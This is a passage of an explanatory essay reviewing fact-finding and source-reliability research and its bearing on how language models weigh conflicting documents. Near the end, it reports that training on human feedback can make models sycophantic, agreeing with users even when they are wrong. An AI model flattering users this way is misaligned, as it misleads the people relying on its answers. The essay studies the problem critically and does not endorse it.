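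A more serious weakness is that the same ratings supplied both the initial quality scores and the answer key. Sorting the stories by their initial scores would have produced a perfect result. The two-layer version had no access to the ratings, which may be the only reason it scored lower. A fairer baseline would have ranked each story by the average rating of its source's other stories.

One comparison did use outside data, from a 2010 poll that asked which television news sources were "mostly fair". The framework's ranking had a correlation of 0.714 with the poll's, where 1 means the same order, while rankings by number of stories and by average rating each had a correlation of only 0.143. This is better evidence that the calculation added something to the raw ratings, although the poll measured a reputation for fairness and not accuracy.

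Mukherjee and Weikum later collected a larger set of NewsTrust stories for *Leveraging Joint Interactions for Credibility Analysis in News Communities* (2015), and named the 2011 framework among the work closest to their own. Many NewsTrust reviewers were professional journalists or subject experts, but the average story had only 1.59 reviews. Among magazines, *Rolling Stone*, the *New York Review of Books* and *The Nation* were the most trusted, and the *Weekly Standard*, *Commentary* and *National Review* the least. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether this pattern reflects the magazines' journalism or the members' politics.

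Mukherjee and Weikum withheld the test stories' ratings from their model to avoid using the same ratings twice. The model learned how much to rely on each reviewer and combined this with the source, topic and language of a story. Its mean squared error was 0.33, against 0.41 for a model that averaged the reviewers' predicted ratings. Withholding the ratings makes this a sounder test of prediction, but the model still predicts readers' opinions.

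### Ranking treatments by what patients write

The medical study examined claims that a particular treatment works for a particular disease, which clinical evidence can settle independently of readers' opinions. It did not use trust in sources and belief in claims to update each other. Vydiswaran and colleagues weighted all forum users equally to see how much could be learned from the text alone.

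The program first searched for posts that linked the disease to the treatment. It took synonyms from Wikipedia's redirects, so a search for "impotence" also found "ED". Posts also had to contain at least one word that expresses treatment. The program had learned such words from well-known pairs of diseases and treatments, such as diabetes and insulin. The search could miss replies that referred to the drug only as "it".

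The program then scored the opinion words in each post, using a list of more than 7,000 words marked for polarity and strength. Vydiswaran and colleagues tried several rules, and the one that worked best was

- post score = (total strength of positive words − total strength of negative words) ÷ number of positive and negative words

If strong words count 2 and weak words 1, a post with one strong positive word and one weak negative word scores (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.5. But the words may not describe the treatment. For example, a patient who writes that a terrible pain disappeared is using negative words to report a success.

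To score a treatment, the program averaged the scores of up to 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts that the search engine ranked higher. A post at rank r out of n had the weight log(n + 1 − r), and the program divided the weighted total by n. Vydiswaran and colleagues wanted to measure strength of opinion rather than popularity, but these weights grow with the number of posts. If every post had the same positive score, a treatment with 1,000 posts would score almost four times as high as one with ten. The program then ranked the treatments for each disease.

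The data came from 18 million posts in Yahoo! Health groups and eight medical forums. The six conditions were AIDS, arthritis, asthma, cancer, impotence and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Vydiswaran and colleagues listed 106 approved treatments and 93 invalid ones. The invalid treatments included discredited or controversial remedies, as well as common products, such as vitamins, that people with the disease often mention but that do not specifically treat it.

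One test combined five approved treatments for a disease with all the invalid ones, and the other used ten of each. The main measure was mean average precision. For each approved treatment in a ranking, it takes the share of treatments from the top down to that one that are approved, then averages those shares. If the only two approved treatments are in first and third place, the result is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83. The table also gives the share of the top five treatments that are approved.

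| Test and measure | Random order | Number of posts | Opinion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few approved, average precision | 0.385 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Few approved, share of top five | 0.271 | 0.339 | 0.369 |
| Equal numbers, average precision | 0.562 | 0.591 | 0.596 |
| Equal numbers, share of top five | 0.496 | 0.536 | 0.524 |

When approved treatments were scarce, reading the opinion words worked better than counting posts. The top five contained 1.8 approved treatments on average instead of 1.7, a statistically significant difference. With equal numbers of approved and other treatments, the two methods were practically tied. The first result may be somewhat inflated, because Vydiswaran and colleagues compared their scoring rules on the cancer treatments and then kept cancer in the test. They also built the 150 test cases by repeatedly sampling from the same six lists, so the cases are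 far from independent.

### Adding false treatments to a database

Vydiswaran and colleagues treated a website that recommends treatments as a database of claims and proposed to rate it by the average score of its claims. They simulated good and bad sites by starting with up to 15 approved treatments for a disease and gradually replacing them, first with discredited treatments and then with common products such as paracetamol. The database score fell for all six diseases as discredited treatments replaced approved ones, but the common products made less difference.

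For arthritis, the score began to rise again once about 70% of the entries were invalid. The approved arthritis treatments had negative scores, while the common products scored close to zero, so adding them pulled the average up. One likely reason for the negative scores is that people with a painful chronic disease use many negative words whatever treatment they are discussing. A site that recommended only irrelevant products for arthritis would therefore score higher than one that listed the approved treatments. Vydiswaran and colleagues concluded that the scores need adjusting for each disease before anyone uses them to compare sites.

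### Do patients' reports show what works?

The method depends on patients writing more favourably about treatments that work. Vydiswaran and colleagues accepted that single posts are unreliable, but argued that combining many of them reduces the noise. Averaging cancels errors that vary from post to post, but not errors that most posts share, such as the bias that results when patients who improve are more likely to write.

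Reporting bias seems to inflate the benefits described in online product reviews. In *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, de Barra compared Amazon reviews with clinical trials. Reviewers of Benecol, a product for lowering cholesterol, reported an average fall of 45 mg/dl, compared with 14 in trials. For CholestOff, a similar product, the average fall was 30 mg/dl in reviews and 13 in trials.

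Reviews can also rank treatments wrongly, because they exaggerate some more than others. Trials found almost no difference between these two products, but Benecol led by 15 mg/dl in reviews. For weight loss, the exaggeration did not differ significantly between the drug orlistat and the Atkins diet. De Barra did not test forums, where the bias may be weaker because people also come for help when a treatment is failing. People who buy products online may also differ from trial participants in ways that affect their results.

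Trials are an imperfect standard too. In Science News' *Online reviews can make over-the-counter drugs look way too effective*, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis calls published trial evidence a mixture of evidence-based medicine and hearsay. Average results are also a poor predictor of which patients will benefit, according to the article. These are reasons to be cautious about trials, but they don't make unselected testimony more accurate.

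Patients may be more reliable about side effects, which they often notice themselves. In *People on Drugs*, Mukherjee, Weikum and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2014) used 2.8 million forum posts to identify the side effects of six families of drugs. They restored the loop in which trust in users and belief in their claims inform each other, and trained their model on part of the Mayo Clinic's lists of side effects. On the rest, the model was right 82% of the time, compared with about 58% for a method that counted posts. An ordinary classifier with the same features and expert labels came within about four points of the model, so the loop accounts for only a small part of the gain.

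Mukherjee and colleagues also treated highly emotional language as a reason to doubt a post, whereas the 2011 study counted strong words as strong evidence about the treatment. In *Language-Aware Truth Assessment of Fact Candidates*, Nakashole and Mitchell (2014) likewise gave more weight to sources that write objectively. They asked people to judge whether news articles were trustworthy and, in a separate task, whether they were subjective. Of the articles that most judges considered untrustworthy, 74% were also rated subjective by most judges in the other task.

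Neutral prose can still spread a false claim. To illustrate objective writing, Nakashole and Mitchell use a Wikipedia sentence that reports the theory that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Their formula gives a claim credit for every objective document that mentions it, whether the document endorses or rejects it. The content-driven framework doesn't make this distinction either.

### Errors in the answer key

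Some of the medical study's labels, which came from WebMD, Yahoo! Health and Wikipedia, look wrong. The paper's sample of the list includes ipratropium, Atrovent and Apovent among the invalid treatments for COPD. Atrovent and Apovent are brand names for ipratropium, which doctors routinely prescribe for COPD, so three of the study's ten invalid COPD treatments appear to be a single valid one. The sample also lists selenium and quercetin as approved for cancer, though both are dietary supplements and neither is an established cancer treatment. It lists selenium as an invalid treatment for AIDS and arthritis.

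A program that correctly ranked ipratropium highly for COPD would therefore score lower, and one that wrongly recommended selenium to cancer patients would score higher. Such scoring errors could have raised or lowered the reported accuracy. They matter because the method beat counting posts by only 0.033 even in the more favourable test.

Vydiswaran and colleagues presented the work as a feasibility study and did not try to build the most accurate method. They expected users to examine each claim themselves, using the ranking to decide what to examine first and to spot suspicious claims. The results partly support that modest aim, since the ranking beat chance when approved treatments were scarce. But the study did not test the method with patients, so it cannot show whether reading the retrieved posts would help them judge a treatment or expose them to more persuasive testimonials.

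## What this work anticipated about language models

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents for a question, and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, answers from them. When the documents disagree, the system needs some way to choose, which is close to a fact-finder's task. A model can also answer without any documents, in which case it is itself a source and someone has to check its statements. Fact-finding helps less here because it works by comparing sources with one another.

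### Evidence, origins and perspectives

After Roth moved to the University of Pennsylvania, Zhang, Ives and Roth extended LCA to sources that write prose (*Evidence-based Trustworthiness*, 2019). They call LCA "our prior work" and reuse SimpleLCA, almost unchanged, as one half of their model, JELTA.

That half handles sources that say outright whether a claim is true. The other half handles sources that publish an article and leave readers to draw the conclusion. A textual entailment program, which judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, compares the article with the claim. Such programs make many mistakes, so JELTA also estimates how far to rely on each judgment. It sets the probability of seeing a source's evidence for a true claim at

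- R(s) × φ(e)

where R(s) is the rate at which the source gives true evidence and φ(e), between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the program's reading. If R(s) is 0.8, the result is 0.72 for a reading with a reliability of 0.9 and 0.40 for one with a reliability of 0.5. JELTA can also count a rebuttal against a claim, which the content-driven framework could not.

Zhang and colleagues tested JELTA on 201 rumours that journalists had labelled true or false. It was about 4% more accurate than voting on the articles, and about 16% more accurate than methods that used only outright statements, including SimpleLCA. Most of the gain therefore came from reading the articles rather than from weighing their sources. The entailment program that read the articles needed extra training on labelled headlines from the same collection of rumours. Before that training, voting on its judgments gave the right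 verdict less than 40% of the time.

JELTA assumes that sources act independently. A year later, Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020), in *Who said it, and Why?*, took up copying, which the 2013 paper had left to future work. Their example is a rumour that Facebook would soon charge its users, which began on the website National Report and spread to other sites and social media. Their program searches for earlier versions of a claim and works out from the surrounding text who made each one. It then merges different names for the same source, such as "NY Post" and "nypost.com", and links each statement to the ones that led to it. In a vote, it counts only the sources at the start of each chain, so ten sites that cite National Report would add nothing to National Report's single vote.

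Voting and SimpleLCA were more accurate on FactCheck.org claims when they used these traced sources than when they treated each of the top ten search results as a source. But Zhang and colleagues had used FactCheck.org's answers to these questions to train the program that judged each source's position, and they mention no separate test set. Tracing also misses sites that copy without giving credit, though AccuVote could still detect such copying through shared errors.

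Sihao Chen, Roth and others dropped the assumption that one claim in each set is true. *Seeing Things from a Different Angle* (2019) describes a system that takes a disputed claim, such as one about using animals for entertainment, and collects perspectives on it. The system should group perspectives that mean the same thing, mark each group as supporting or opposing the claim, and find evidence for each group. According to *PerspectroScope* (2019), which demonstrates a working system, such a claim has many valid responses and no single best one. The work continues Roth's interest in evidence, but it doesn't estimate anyone's reliability.

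### How models treat documents that disagree

Roth returned to factual disagreement in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored. The researchers took 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous and looked at up to ten Google results for each. For about 25% of the questions, the results suggested more than one answer. This is a broad definition of conflict, covering any case in which two documents, read separately, lead to different answers. Only 29% of the questions with conflicting results had an answer that at least half of the documents supported. When asked why they had chosen one answer over another, annotators most often said that the majority supported it, which is the voting rule.

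Conflicts lowered the accuracy of all three language models in the study. One of them, Phi-3-Medium, gave exactly correct answers 52.6% of the time when shown a few examples and 54.7% of the time when trained on the annotators' explanations. The paper's review of earlier research cites the work on perspectives but no fact-finding paper, so it is connected to the earlier work more through its author and problem than through its method. Later work by others, including *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), cites this 2024 paper.

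Another paper that cites it, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), tests directly whether models consider who made a claim. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Eleven models preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts.

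Repetition could reverse that preference. When a government agency contradicted a social media account, showing the account's table twice made every model favour the account, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Showing two accounts with one table each had a similar effect, a shift of 34 points. Naming both accounts above a single table shifted the result by only 6 points. The models were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources. Voting and fact-finders would both count the repeated account once, so on this point the models did worse than the 2010 baseline.

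The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to pick an answer without step-by-step reasoning, so newer systems may behave differently. Schuster and colleagues also cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model, using extra training and an instruction to consider credibility. The main text of their paper doesn't cite the fact-finding papers, so the link between them is a resemblance, although the paper does cite Roth's later work.

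### Fact-finding inside retrieval

The models in that experiment had no record from which to judge a source. RA-RAG, a method from Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, builds one. It puts a set of questions to a language model once for each source, showing the model only that source's documents, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It starts with a weight of 1 for every source and repeats three steps:

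- for each question, choose the answer whose sources have the largest total weight
- reliability of a source = the share of its answers that match the chosen ones
- new weight = number of sources × reliability − 1

In one example, six sources were asked when a television series returned. Three had no answer, two gave November 2018, and one gave November 2017, which was correct. Voting selects 2018. RA-RAG had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 for the two sources behind 2018, for a total weight of 1.48, and 0.89 for the source behind 2017, for a weight of 4.34.

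This is the loop of a fact-finder, but it only resembles Roth's work. Hwang and colleagues adapted it from a 2014 method for combining answers from paid online workers, and their references include nothing by Roth's group.

The test of RA-RAG used nine simulated sources. Reliable sources were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. Each source had documents for about 60% of the questions. The table gives accuracy in percent with the model Llama 3 8B.

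| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Voting | RA-RAG | Weights from true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a method that was given each source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were unreliable. The simulation made this easier because it drew each unreliable source's wrong answers independently from a set of nine, so those sources seldom agreed. If all seven had copied the same wrong answers, those answers would have won the first vote, and the loop would then have raised the seven sources' weights.

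Results on real material were more modest. For 244 posts by an account on X that shares breaking news, RA-RAG estimated a reliability of 0.66, when the actual figure was 0.74. It judged 79.5% of the posts correctly, compared with 73.8% for calling every post true.

A simpler approach is to give a language model the conflicting values and ask which are right. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini against voting and three other truth-discovery methods. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. The model's best scores were 0.78 on book authors, 0.82 on films and 0.91 on flights. The best older method on each scored 0.70, 0.80 and 0.82. Replacing the flight numbers with meaningless labels lowered the model's best score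 on flights only to 0.90, so it was not simply recalling timetables.

The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because Kucuk and colleagues picked the best of 16 prompts for each dataset after seeing the results. The model considered one book, film or flight at a time, so it couldn't learn a source's record from other items. Part of its lead on flights probably came from recognizing the same time in different formats, which the older methods treated as rival claims. The result also depended on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 22% of the correct flight values with the same prompt. The paper doesn't cite Roth's group either, and none of its baselines comes from that group.

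Other systems assign reliability in advance. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's relevance score by a fixed number for its type of source. On 120 health documents, the share of good documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. This resembles the use of source groups in generalized fact-finding, and it works only if the source labels are true. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can't establish whether a label is true from text alone, because anyone who can write the text can also write the label. Verifying the label requires a check outside the text, such as a cryptographic code that only the real source can produce. Fact-finders have the same weakness, since they take the record of who said what as given.

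### When the model is the source

Roth's recent statements about language models mostly concern the systems around them. In the abstract for *On Reasoning & Retrieving LLMs*, a February 2026 Duke Computer Science lecture, he wrote that it remains difficult to support decisions reliably when they depend on understanding language and on information from varied sources. He gave fundamental reasons for this, from computational complexity to how data is organized, and said they "are here to stay". He recommended using language models for what they do well and leaving decisions to specialized models and solvers.

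In a podcast summarized by Appen, a company that supplies data for training AI, Roth argued that retrieval is hard partly because relevant evidence may be split across sources and the sources may contradict each other. He also distinguished visible failures from invisible ones. Users notice a wrong answer if they already know the right one, but they may miss the same error in a financial analysis that draws on several internal systems. Neither the abstract nor the summary mentions fact-finding. *MoNaCo*, from Roth's group CCG, introduces questions that each require dozens or even hundreds of pieces of evidence, and it reports a related weakness. Models had poor "retrieval robustness", roughly the ability to use fetched documents without being misled by bad ones, and the problem persisted even in much stronger models.

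A fact-finder should catch invisible failures, but its methods only partly fit a model's own statements because it chooses among claims that sources have made, and a model can produce a claim found in no source. Hwang and colleagues measured this by giving Llama 3 8B documents unrelated to the question. The model should have said that it didn't know, and did so 51% of the time. It answered correctly from memory 26% of the time, and the other 23% of its answers were neither correct nor among the false answers planted in the experiment. A filter that compared each answer with the documents cut this last share to 5%, but it also discarded most of the correct answers from memory. The filter can't work without documents.

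In the terms of the earlier papers, nine answers from one model are closer to nine copies of a website than to nine websites. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time. In a vote over nine answers, that wrong answer wins with a probability of about 90%. Voting finds the model's most frequent answer, which helps if its errors are scattered but hurts if it usually makes the same error.

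Open-ended text is also difficult because it doesn't come as sets of rival claims. Hwang and colleagues excluded questions with no definitive answer to check, such as one about the uses of forests. For longer texts, they suggest splitting the task into short questions that RA-RAG can answer. For a biography, these might be questions about the person's age and home. This would catch a wrong birth date, but not omissions that make an otherwise accurate biography misleading.

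A fact-finder could still treat a language model as one source among many and score it on the claims that can be checked against other sources. The score would be most informative about subjects that many sources cover, and least informative about the obscure questions on which users most need help. Easy claims would also inflate the score, as they do for human sources.

### A user's definition or a user's mistake

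In the spelling experiment, the user wanted British spellings but most sources were American, so it helped to fit the results to the user's prior knowledge. A language model that followed the majority would give such a user American spellings. But a model that adapts to its users may also agree with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

In The AI Report's *The Reliability Problem Holding AI Back* (2026), Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how training on human feedback can teach models to tell people what they want to hear. He explains a cause of this sycophancy but doesn't measure how common it is. The linear program produces a similar result because it treats the user's facts as fixed constraints, so its output can never contradict them.

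Treating the user as one more source, with a trust score of their own, does not solve the problem. It would let strong evidence outweigh a false birth date, but it would also let the majority's American spelling override a user's British spelling, which defines the correct answer for that user and should not be weighed as evidence.

One way to tell sycophancy from a difference in interpretation is to state the question in full. When users disagree about whether Mumbai or Seoul is the largest city, the question should specify the population within official city limits in a given year. If a model still gives each user the answer they prefer, it is being sycophantic. If its answers differ only when "city" is undefined, it may be interpreting the word as each user does.

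Consistency is a weaker test. A user whose population figures all match metropolitan areas probably has a definition in mind, and that definition should predict the user's figures for other cities. But a user who took every birth date from one unreliable website would also be consistent.

It also matters whether the model tells the user about the disagreement. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which a document contradicts what a model has learned. The document's format ranges from a casual post to an official publication, and the model's task ranges from updating personal notes to drafting a public leaflet. According to the paper, a risk-sensitive model would follow the document less often and point out the conflict more often as the stakes rise. The same approach would also suit conflicts with a user's beliefs. A model can answer using the user's definition of a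 city and state that definition, and it can tell a user who believes a wrong birth date what the records show.
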